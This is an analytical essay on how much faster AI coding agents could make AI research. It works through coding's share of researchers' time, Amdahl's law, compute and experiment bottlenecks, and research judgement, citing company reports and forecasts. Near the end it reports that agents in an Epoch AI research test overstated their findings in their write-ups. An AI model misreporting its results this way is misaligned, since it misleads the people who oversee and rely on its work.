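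Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). On Epoch AI's scale, "leads" describes level 4, at which AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result. The figure measures how far automation has gone. The work that AI leads could include some analysis and exclude some difficult coding, so the share of researchers' time spent coding could be higher or lower than 26%.

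### Whose time, and in which unit

Estimates of the coding share can also differ because they cover different people. OpenAI counts any member of its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or otherwise support the work. Anthropic's figures for code output cover everyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months, which Kwa points out would include salespeople who had taken up coding. Most of Owen's participants did research themselves.

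Suppose an organisation has 40 researchers who spend 40% of their time coding, 40 infrastructure engineers who spend 80% and 20 managers who spend 10%. Coding takes up 40% of the researchers' time, which caps the speedup at 1.67 times, but 50% of the whole organisation's time, which caps it at 2 times.

The cap of 2 is correct only if people can change jobs. If coding were instantaneous, the engineers would have 80% of their time free, the researchers 40% and the managers 10%. To double its output, the organisation would need the engineers to take over much of the researchers' and managers' remaining work, such as choosing experiments and settling priorities. If they could not, and every project still needed the same amount of each group's work, the managers would limit the speedup to a factor of 1.11, because they would still have 90% of their work to do. In practice some engineers would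 make good researchers and managers could delegate some decisions, so the speedup would fall somewhere between 1.11 and 2.

The cap also depends on whether coding's share is measured in hours or wages. If the researchers and managers in this organisation earn twice as much as the engineers, coding accounts for 50% of the hours but only 42.5% of the wages, and the cap falls from 2 to 1.74. Wages are the better measure if pay reflects how much an hour of each person's work contributes to research. Jones's model uses shares of spending for a similar reason. But AI companies compete for a small number of well-known researchers, so these researchers' pay may reflect scarcity or reputation as well as what they add in a typical hour.

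Hours and wages do not measure how often coding holds up a result, which was only 30% of the time in the earlier 100-day project. Measuring this in a real project would require recording when each next step was waiting for code. That would be hard because researchers move back and forth between planning, coding and analysis, as Owen found.

For a single researcher who works on one thing at a time, coding makes up the same share of the hours worked and of the delay, but in a large company the two shares could be very different.

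### Before AI tools or now

The coding share used in Amdahl's law should come from before AI tools mattered, but they became important gradually. Anthropic compares its present code output with that of 2021 to 2024. But when Owen's interviews appeared in 2024, programmers were already widely using Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as they type. One participant complained that AI-generated code caused errors that took time to debug. AI probably had only a small effect on how these researchers spent their time, but even the oldest estimate here is not entirely from before AI tools were in use.

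Researchers reallocate their time as coding gets faster, so the share they spend coding now can be very different from the share they spent before. For a researcher who used to spend half of their time coding and now produces eight times as much code, Kwa calculates a present share of 17% if the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 0.5, and 83% if it is 2.

OpenAI's report of November 18, 2026, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, treats how researchers allocate their time as an input to research, along with their use of agents and the cost of that use relative to human labour. It treats lines of code and experiments as outputs. This separation is useful because a company can produce much more code while its staff spend fewer hours on it. But agents had already changed how people worked at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues describe the use of Codex, the company's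 coding agent, as nearly universal among its staff. Time use at OpenAI in late 2026 is therefore evidence about the present share of time spent coding, and estimating p from it would require knowing how much researchers had shifted their time since they began to use agents.

Working with agents also creates new activities. OpenAI reports that over the six months to July 2026, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. The time a person spends instructing an agent and correcting its code belongs to p/S in Amdahl's formula, the coding time that remains after the speedup, but a researcher might record it on a timesheet as planning or review. The timesheet would then show almost no coding, and the coding speedup would look nearly infinite, even though the researcher still spent several hours a week working with agents.

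### One working week counted three ways

People who agree about the date, the unit and whose time to count may still disagree about what counts as coding. Owen distinguishes between writing a first version of an experiment, making an existing program more efficient and debugging, but puts all three under "designing experiments", and puts organising and monitoring training runs under "running experiments". Epoch AI's later list puts code and datasets into one group, and runs and hardware into another.

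Debugging is especially hard to classify because it can turn into analysis halfway through. Fixing a crash caused by a misspelt variable is clearly part of coding. But if a model learns more slowly than expected, the researcher may need to form hypotheses about the cause and run further experiments to test them, and may not know until the end whether the problem was a bug or a discovery.

The boundary between coding and other research work can shift even within one calculation. Kwa lists experiments among the work researchers do besides coding. But he later rejects the idea that more than 90% of coding time went on low-stakes tasks, citing the amount of code review and the number of large experiments in frontier research. Here, at least some of the work on experiments counts as coding. The people who told Kwa that 50% seemed reasonable may also have drawn the line in different places.

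The following table shows how much the time spent coding depends on what counts as coding, using an invented 40-hour week from before AI tools. The narrow definition covers only writing new code. The middle definition adds debugging and preparing data, and the broad one adds looking after training runs and shared infrastructure.

| Activity | Hours | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
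| Writing new code | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Debugging | 7 | – | 7 | 7 |
| Preparing datasets | 3 | – | 3 | 3 |
| Launching and watching runs | 4 | – | – | 4 |
| Sorting out problems with shared infrastructure | 4 | – | – | 4 |
| Choosing ideas and planning experiments | 4 | – | – | – |
| Analysing results | 4 | – | – | – |
| Reading, meetings and writing up | 4 | – | – | – |
| Total hours of coding | | 10 | 20 | 28 |
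| Coding share (p) | | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Amdahl cap | | 1.33 | 2 | 3.3 |

The cap rises from 1.33 to 3.3 even though the researcher does the same things in every column. The broad definition is closest to Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman coder, and the narrow definition suits a tool that completes lines of code as a programmer types.

Using a wider definition of coding also means assuming that AI can do more, because the cap of 3.3 applies only if AI makes watching runs and repairing infrastructure almost instantaneous too. There are signs that agents help with this work. OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Traffic has also fallen in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. But helping a researcher fix an experiment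 is very different from keeping a cluster of thousands of chips running.

Suppose AI makes writing new code ten times faster, debugging and data preparation five times faster, and work on runs and infrastructure twice as fast. The 28 hours in the broad column shrink to 7: one hour on writing new code, two on debugging and data preparation, and four on runs and infrastructure. The other 12 hours don't change, so the week's work takes 19 hours instead of 40, and the researcher works 2.1 times as fast.

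That result is the same under every definition, although it is above the narrow cap of 1.33 and well below the broad cap of 3.3.

Estimates go wrong when they combine the share of time from one definition of coding with the speedup from another. If a forecaster combines the broad share of 70% with the tenfold speedup in writing new code, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 2.7, which is too high by more than a quarter. Combining the narrow share of 25% with the same tenfold speedup gives 1.29, which is much too low. A tenfold speedup on a test of code writing therefore doesn't justify using a coding share that includes time spent watching training runs overnight.

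Half is a reasonable starting estimate for the share of time a typical researcher spent coding before AI tools, if coding includes debugging and data preparation. A share of 25% seems low, given that all of Owen's participants described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. A share of 70% is more plausible for an infrastructure engineer than for a researcher who mostly chooses and interprets experiments. But the evidence is too limited to rule out either figure for a whole company, particularly if "coding" covers everything the superhuman coder would do.

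### Proposals for publishing researchers' time use

Better data would not be very difficult to collect. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues propose about fourteen measures that AI companies could track, including how researchers allocate their time. They consider tracking time one of the most feasible ways to start studying how automation affects human oversight of research, since researchers who spend less time coding might spend more checking what AI systems do. It would also show how far automation had gone, though they expect it to take somewhat more effort than counting staff or recording how a company divides its compute.

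Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations, such as nonprofit research groups, build the time-tracking software. Companies' figures would be easier to compare if they used the same software. But companies may not want competitors to see how their researchers work, and employees may object to detailed monitoring, so Chan and colleagues would let companies share sensitive measures only with outside auditors or a few government officials. The measures they suggest for confidential reports to governments include the distribution of compute and the share of research spending that goes on capital, but not researchers' time.

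Epoch AI suggests asking researchers how much AI helps with each task, and sorting companies' internal records of AI use into categories such as writing experiment code and deciding which experiment to run next. Timesheets could use the same categories. Comparing them with the records of AI use would show whether people now spend less time on the tasks that agents do most. To be useful for Amdahl's law, the timesheets would have to separate researchers from support staff, debugging from analysis, and supervising agents from everything else.

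Kwa would like Anthropic to measure how its researchers divide their time now, because comparing this with how they divided it before AI would show how easily code replaces other work. But figures from a single month would not give the share of time spent coding before AI, and the estimate of one half is not reliable enough to use for the comparison.

Companies could try to estimate how researchers spent their time before AI by asking some of them to work without it for a few weeks and recording what they did. The main difficulty is getting people to work without AI. Kwa recounts that METR could not carry out a randomised trial of AI's effect on developers because they so strongly preferred to use it. Old calendars and code histories may be the best evidence left, but a code history shows when somebody saved a change and gives little indication of how many hours it took.

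## Experiment compute and waiting for runs

Estimates of the coding share are based on people's hours, but the attention project also needed two training runs of about 31 hours each on eight chips. Runs limit research because each takes time to finish, however quickly someone wrote the code, and because a company can afford only so many. Buying more chips allows more runs but often does little to shorten each one.

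### When waiting delays research

Suppose each round of a project takes a researcher five days of work, followed by a three-day training run during which the researcher does nothing else. A round then takes eight days. If coding takes half of the five days and becomes ten times faster, as in the attention project, the work shrinks to 2.75 days and the round to 5.75. The project goes 1.39 times as fast, although the researcher works 1.82 times as fast.

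A researcher with several projects can work on one while another's run is in progress. Rounds then finish as often as the researcher can do the work, which is every 5 days before AI and every 2.75 days with it, so output rises by the full factor of 1.82. But this requires enough chips for the runs to overlap. If the researcher's share of the chips can handle only one run at a time, rounds can't finish more often than every 3 days, and output rises by a factor of only 1.67. The chips, which were idle for two days in every five before AI, are then always busy, so even faster coding wouldn't raise output further.

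Waiting time also gets harder to fill as the work gets faster. If each round of a project takes five days of work and three days of running, two projects keep a researcher busy. If AI cut the work to half a day, the researcher would need seven projects, all worth doing and none dependent on another's results. When each experiment depends on the last, working on other projects doesn't shorten the sequence, so ten three-day runs still take at least 30 days.

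Adding chips shortens a run only up to a point, because training adjusts the model in many small steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this the "serial depth" of experiments. A company with more compute can run more streams of experiments side by side, but it needs technical advances such as faster chips to shorten each stream.

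The longest waits are for full-size models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that these training runs can take three months or more. Companies can partly avoid this wait by repeatedly improving a finished model with further training, or by finding methods that need less training. Nobody has direct evidence of how much these workarounds can help.

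### Three companies with the same total compute

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment from May 2025, separates headcount, compute and calendar time. It describes three hypothetical companies that each use 10 million H100-years of computation to improve their algorithms.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
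| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All like today's median | Similar to today's mix | All like the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. To them, the chips would seem 50 times slower, so a 31-hour run would feel like a 65-day wait.

SlowCorp has as much compute as NormalCorp but very little time to think. Its staff could run a vast number of experiments at once, but they would have to design most of them before seeing any results. The post estimates that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its own year to match SlowCorp's progress. If so, the similar step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should also make research at least 10 times as fast, and the post's best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has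 to explain why slowing researchers down would matter so much more than speeding them up.

One possible explanation is that extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The post allows for this by making the steps in headcount unequal: NormalCorp has 5 times SlowCorp's staff, but AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's. If the benefit of more staff grows as the 0.7 power of headcount in the first step and the 0.3 power in the second, each step multiplies the benefit by about 3. A week may also be an unusually awkward length for a project because people need time to get started, which would exaggerate SlowCorp's difficulties.

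Another explanation is that companies already balance their spending on people and chips. A wheat farm would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its usual water, but would gain hardly anything from a hundred times as much. The post gives two reasons to doubt that this matters much in AI. First, research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making researchers' work useless. Second, aliens who had the same chips but thought 50 times more slowly than people could use the same reasoning to conclude that working at human speed would barely help them.

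Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks we can tell the two situations apart by whether researchers ask for more chips. If experiments were not a bottleneck for the aliens, they would have more chips than they could write code for and would not ask for more. Human researchers do ask for more, which suggests that compute already holds them back. But Davidson concedes that the aliens could probably use extra chips too, for example to search automatically through many model designs.

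The thought experiment tests the effect of scarce compute rather than of waiting, because it excludes any advantage or disadvantage from how long a run can last. It also speeds up everything researchers do, whereas a superhuman coder would speed up only part of their work. The figures of 10 and 20 are therefore not estimates of what faster coding alone could achieve.

### Coding agents use chips too

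Experiments take up a large share of companies' research compute. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of models it released. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, basic research and models the companies never released. Kokotajlo and Lifland's typical month, in which most compute goes into one big run, therefore looks unrepresentative.

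In practice, AI companies' compute keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But a company gets those chips by raising money and placing orders, not by writing code faster. To isolate the effect of faster coding, we have to compare a company that has AI coders with the same company without them, buying chips at the same rate in both cases. Better models eventually bring in revenue that pays for more chips, but this takes longer than putting a new model to work on research.

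AI coders also need chips, some of which could otherwise be used for experiments. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman coder uses 5% of a company's compute budget, and AutomatedCorp's researchers use 20% of its chips.

### How much faster research goes with the same chips

The formula from Redwood Research that converts researcher uplift into research speedup comes from its researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

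research speedup = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here is the researcher uplift, and the compute term equals 1 if experiment compute doesn't change. The table below shows results for Greenblatt's preferred labour exponent and the two alternatives he considers somewhat plausible.

| Researcher uplift | Labour exponent 0.3 | Labour exponent 0.55 | Labour exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.46 | 1.62 |
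| 2.83 | 1.37 | 1.77 | 2.07 |
| Needed to double research speed | 10.1 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

If researchers spent half their time coding, Amdahl's law would cap the uplift at 2, so even instantaneous coding would make research only 1.46 times as fast. If code substituted for other work as easily as in the Cobb-Douglas case, an eightfold coding speedup would give an uplift of 2.83, which is still too little to double research speed. Doubling it requires an uplift of 3.5. Under Amdahl's law, instantaneous coding could produce that uplift only if coding took up at least 72% of researchers' time.

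If coding agents took a fifth of the experiment compute, they would offset part of the gain. The compute term would fall to 0.8^0.45, or 0.90, and an uplift of 2 would make research 1.32 times as fast.

Doubling capabilities progress takes more uplift than doubling research speed, because about a third of that progress comes from bigger training runs. Greenblatt's figures imply that it would take an uplift of about 5.3, and he understands that the model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, implies about 8. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, which would mean an uplift of 40 if the fourfold gain it reported measured researcher uplift. Greenblatt is very sceptical of that figure and suspects that Anthropic's survey measured something looser than researcher uplift.

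*My picture of the present in AI*, from 2026, estimates that when engineering is 1.6 times faster, overall AI progress is only about 1.15 times as fast as usual. Greenblatt's formula would give 1.20 if all of researchers' work were 1.6 times faster. A lower figure makes sense if engineering is only part of that work.

The formula is Cobb-Douglas, so it has no upper limit, but Greenblatt trusts it only while neither input changes by more than a factor of about 30. It applies to faster staff, not more staff, and he thinks a company whose staff work four times as fast is much better off than one with four times as many people.

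At the opposite extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which algorithmic progress depends only on experiment compute. Its labour exponent is effectively zero, so a superhuman coder would not speed up research in this model. The paper makes this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the model simple, not because anyone has shown that labour doesn't matter.

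### The ceiling when compute is fixed

A stricter formula lets labour and compute substitute for each other only imperfectly. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, examines a version that gives the two inputs equal weight. With L for labour and E for experiment compute, each as a multiple of today's level,

research speedup = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

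Suppose compute stays at 1 and ρ is −0.2, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero while the compute term stays at 0.5. However much labour a company adds, research can therefore go at most 0.5^(1/ρ) = 0.5^(−5) = 32 times as fast as today.

| Labour | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
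| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 2.45 | 2.77 | 3.16 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 3.92 | 5.99 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

The ceilings are lower than those for coding and other work at the same σ. Researchers can use the time they save on coding for analysis, but not to get more chips.

With an uplift of 2, the result barely depends on ρ, ranging only from 1.33 to 1.41, while Greenblatt's range of labour exponents gives 1.23 to 1.62. So if only coding gets faster, the relative importance of labour and compute today matters more than the height of the ceiling. The ceiling becomes important when AI takes over most research work and labour grows a hundredfold or more.

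Sceptics of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, have borrowed values of ρ from other industries. Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings between roughly 2 and 100. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

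Davidson argues, in part, that the economic estimates don't fit AI research. They typically come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and they measure the effect of hiring more workers rather than making the same workers faster or cleverer. They also tend to cover short periods. If a factory suddenly doubles its workforce, workers queue for the same machines at first, but over time the factory can reorganise production around the larger workforce.

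Greenblatt objects to the formula itself. It treats compute and labour alike, so it also limits how much extra compute can help a fixed amount of labour. Since 2012, compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, while the human labour devoted to frontier research has grown by three or four. If compute and labour were poor substitutes, the shortage of labour should have made extra chips nearly worthless, yet companies keep buying them.

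Davidson accepts this as a strong argument against the simple version. He thinks it is weaker if the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest training run, rather than total compute. Suppose each such experiment uses 1% of the compute of the largest run. A company with ten times the compute of its largest run could then run 1,000 of them. If its total compute grows fourfold while its largest run grows fivefold, it can run 800. By this measure, the supply of experiments may have shrunk over the past decade.

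### Opposite answers from the same companies

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues consider the evidence on substitution between compute and staff inconclusive. In 2025, two of them, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution from spending at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as the relative prices of the two changed.

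Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies needed the two in nearly fixed proportions, they would have spent a growing share of their research budgets on staff. They did not, and Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour and compute substitute for each other easily and there would be no ceiling.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, whose price rose because the largest training runs grew so quickly. This gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the margin of error easily includes zero. If the elasticity is zero and experiments are already the scarce input, faster coding would not speed up research unless it also produced more experiments.

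Whitfill and Wu preferred the second version but did not put much weight on it. Their staff counts included people who don't do research. For research compute, they took OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year. This assumption nearly fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the estimate of about zero could be badly wrong.

Spending can also give a rough idea of the labour exponent. A company that wanted the most research for its money would keep shifting its budget until another dollar spent on staff added as much as another dollar spent on chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that labour's share of spending would then equal the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by 1%.

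By one estimate, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Whitfill and Wu's best figures for OpenAI in 2024 were $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes labour's share 41%. But Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute, excluding final training runs. With the same salaries, labour's share would be 13%. The figures for other companies are even less clear, and Epoch AI could not separate staffing from Anthropic's other expenses.

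Using spending shares of 13%, 33% and 41% as labour exponents would turn an uplift of 2 into research speedups of 1.10, 1.26 and 1.33. These are all below Greenblatt's 1.46, but they may understate the value of faster coding. Spending shares reflect what companies gain by hiring more people, and doubling everyone's speed is worth more than doubling the headcount because new staff have to coordinate and may duplicate each other's work. Companies also can't simply hire more of the best researchers, so their spending may not show how much they would value having more of them.

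Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could measure how much research progress depends on labour and on experiment compute by giving teams random amounts of each. This would be expensive, though using AI labour would make it cheaper. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both.

### Guesses about 900 times as much labour

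Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They considered a hypothetical company in which 30 AI copies replace each employee and every copy thinks 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much cognitive labour and enough extra chips to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the usual rate.

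The researchers guessed that AI progress might go between 2 and 20 times as fast. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said experiments were already waiting for compute. In the equal-weight formula, a 900-fold increase in labour gives a speedup of about 2 times if ρ is −1, 10 times if ρ is −0.2 and 17 times if ρ is −0.1. The interviews are therefore compatible with almost anything from severe to mild bottlenecks. Greenblatt's formula would give 42 times, but 900 is far outside the range he intended it for, and much of the increase comes from extra copies rather than from speed.

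Forethought found the interviewees through its professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviewees also imagined AI doing every part of the job. If 900 times as much labour of every kind might only double the pace of progress, faster coding alone would increase it by less.

Their comments on small and large experiments are more relevant to coding. Small experiments need little compute, and coding time usually limits how many a researcher runs. Faster coding would let researchers run many more. It would help less with large experiments, because researchers have usually fixed most of the bugs at a small scale first. The research speedup from faster coding therefore depends partly on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

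### Methods that work only at a large scale

Some methods are much better than their predecessors only in large models. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, which processes text one step at a time. In training runs of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same performance. At 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, it needed 26 times less. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, a modern transformer would need more than 20,000 times less compute than the LSTM.

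A team that tested the two designs only at the smallest scale would greatly underestimate the transformer. Some of Forethought's interviewees expected small tests to miss other improvements too. One suspected that training on people's ratings of a model's answers, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4, would not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. Small tests can also lead teams to overestimate ideas. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many that looked good at a small scale and then failed at a large one.

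The transformer result also gives reason to doubt how much past progress came from researchers' labour. Most of the estimated 20,000-fold gain came from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both changes helped more as companies built larger training runs. Some progress that looks like a steady flow of new discoveries may therefore have come from using a few old ones at larger scale, and faster coders could not have sped up that progress without the larger runs.

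The evidence for this is thin. The experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the 20,000-fold figure depends on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models improved during the year before its post without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that depend on scale. If better data drives much of the progress, AI coders may have more work to do that needs few large runs.

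Researchers already predict the results of large runs from small ones, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these predictions. They are unsure whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Davidson argues that if they do, progress should have slowed over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of compute. A commenter on his post replied that a company can raise its spending on each model from $1 million to $100 million and still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the full scale. The number of large experiments at each company may therefore not have fallen.

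A company could also choose a smaller final model, so that researchers could do many experiments near its full size. The comments on *Slow corporations* discuss aiming for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. That would use about a thousandth of the training compute, a loss the discussion equates to a little over four years of progress in algorithms. The trade might be worthwhile for a fully automated company that could recover the loss quickly. If research went 1.46 times as fast, recovering it would take nearly three years.

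### Getting more research out of each chip

Even if chips stay equally scarce, faster coders can get more use out of them. Denain and Wu point out that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because hardware sits idle between runs, during debugging and after jobs fail. If a company wasted a fifth of its experiment compute this way and AI coders eliminated the waste, it would have 1.25 times as much useful compute. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then go 11% faster, in addition to any gain from labour. With an uplift of 2, the total research speedup would be 1.62 rather than 1.46.

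The interviewees disagreed about how much there is to gain. One thought the benefit would be large if "bugs" included experiments based on a confused question, though avoiding those takes more than good coding. Another said companies had already optimised their use of chips, particularly in large experiments. AI systems could also monitor every run and stop it once the result was clear, which would free chips for other work without anyone needing better ideas.

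Choosing better experiments might save far more compute than fixing crashes. One interviewee suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value. Another thought that people already choose well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Choosing well requires research judgement, which a superhuman coder may not have.

AI coders could also write code that reduces the compute each run needs. If they halved the compute for every experiment, a company could run twice as many on the same chips. If the uplift were also 2, research would go twice as fast. But this kind of optimisation has a limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already reaches 50% of the hardware's maximum efficiency and so can improve by at most a factor of two.

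Better training algorithms have a much higher limit. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, they cut the cost of training a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. Researchers who can learn what they need from models of that size can now run hundreds of experiments for what one cost in 2019. But companies have used the savings on their largest models to train more capable ones, rather than to train the same ones for less. If experiments have to grow with those models to be useful, better algorithms don't let a company run many more of them.

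## Analysis, judgement and the choice of research direction

A company that can't afford many more experiments can still learn more from the ones it runs if its researchers choose them well and interpret the results correctly. Both depend on research judgement, which would be most of the work left to people if machines wrote all the code.

### The work that remains

In the attention project, choosing the idea, designing the experiment, analysing the results and deciding what to do next took 16 of the researcher's 40 hours. None of these steps needs much code, so a superhuman coder could take over only the other 24 hours of work.

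AI coding also creates more output to check. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight cases of coding agents working on old scientific programs. The agents could update the programs and make them faster, but much of the work shifted from writing code to checking results. A program can run quickly and without errors and still give a wrong answer that only a specialist would notice.

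Mistakes get through even in mathematics, where readers can check an argument line by line. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a collection of AI-generated mathematical results on October 6. The next day, the company revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. A comparable mistake in AI research, such as accidentally including test questions in the training data, could make a useless method look successful until a company had used a great deal of compute on it.

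### Why a few hours can decide the value of a project

Amdahl's law accounts for how long a step takes but not how well someone does it. Choosing the idea took 4 of the 40 hours in the attention project, so choosing instantly would make the researcher only 1.11 times as fast. Choosing better ideas could help much more. Suppose one project in ten leads to an improvement the company adopts. If better choices raised this to three in twenty, the same hours and chips would produce 1.5 times as many improvements.

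A badly chosen project wastes all the work and compute that follow the choice. In the attention project, that would be 36 hours of work and about 500 chip-hours. If coding were ten times faster, the wasted work would fall to 18 hours, but the wasted compute would stay the same.

Whether faster coding makes careful choice more valuable therefore depends on whether researchers' time or chips are scarce. Suppose four extra hours of thought would raise a project's chance of success from 10% to 12%. Before AI, the extra thought lengthens the project from 40 hours to 44 and yields 9% more successes per hour worked. With coding ten times faster, it lengthens the project from 22 hours to 26 and yields only 1.5% more, because failed projects now take less of the researcher's time. But if chips are scarce, the extra thought yields 20% more successes from the same number of runs, however fast the coding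 is.

Judgement therefore matters most where experiments take a lot of time or computing power. A researcher who can test an idea in two minutes on one chip may do better to test it than to think about it. A company deciding whether to use a new method in a three-month training run has to think first, since it may not get another attempt for a long time.

### What OpenAI's agents finish without help

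OpenAI estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October 2026. EconoTimes reports that for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If people learn which tasks agents are good at, the success rate can rise even if the agents stay the same.

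The figures also cover only the work people chose to delegate. A researcher who doesn't trust an agent to pick a research direction won't ask it to, so the agent's weakness never appears in them as a failure. In September OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still have to decide which tasks are worth doing and define them well.

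People also stay involved after they delegate a task. In OpenAI's data up to July, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed an intervention. Interventions are counted the same whether a person reminds the agent where a file is or points out that the whole experiment tests the wrong thing, although only the second involves human judgement rescuing a project.

The agents were not consistently better at coding than at tasks that require judgement. They succeeded far more often at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing inference and serving code (25%). Monitoring requires some judgement, because a sudden jump in the loss may be harmless or may mean that the run is failing. Writing inference code is much closer to pure coding. The two kinds of task may also differ in length and difficulty, so the gap doesn't prove that agents find judgement easier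 than coding.

Troubleshooting also mixes judgement with coding. To repair a broken experiment, an agent has to guess what went wrong, test the guess and write a fix. OpenAI's staff report that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure, which fits the falling attendance at its office hours. The Rundown AI gives an example from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed and repaired a broken pipeline, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

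An agent that keeps a run working properly speeds up work that a narrow definition of coding leaves out, but it doesn't help researchers choose which runs are worth starting.

### When agents run the whole project

A more direct way to test an AI system's judgement is to give it an open research problem and enough compute, and let it decide what to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI, in which models had to invent a training method that would match a recent human one they had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes.

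OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. If the human method had raised a test score from 50 to 70, the two agents would have raised it to 53 and 50.4. The agents also overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

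This was a demanding test because Epoch AI compared the agents with a method that had worked well enough to publish, and many human researchers who try to improve on standard training methods find nothing comparable. The result also concerns only one invention. It does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher, but it does suggest that being able to write and run experiments is far from knowing which ones to run.

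In July 2026 METR compared people and agents on a problem with a clear score, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants in this public contest train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. It concluded that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

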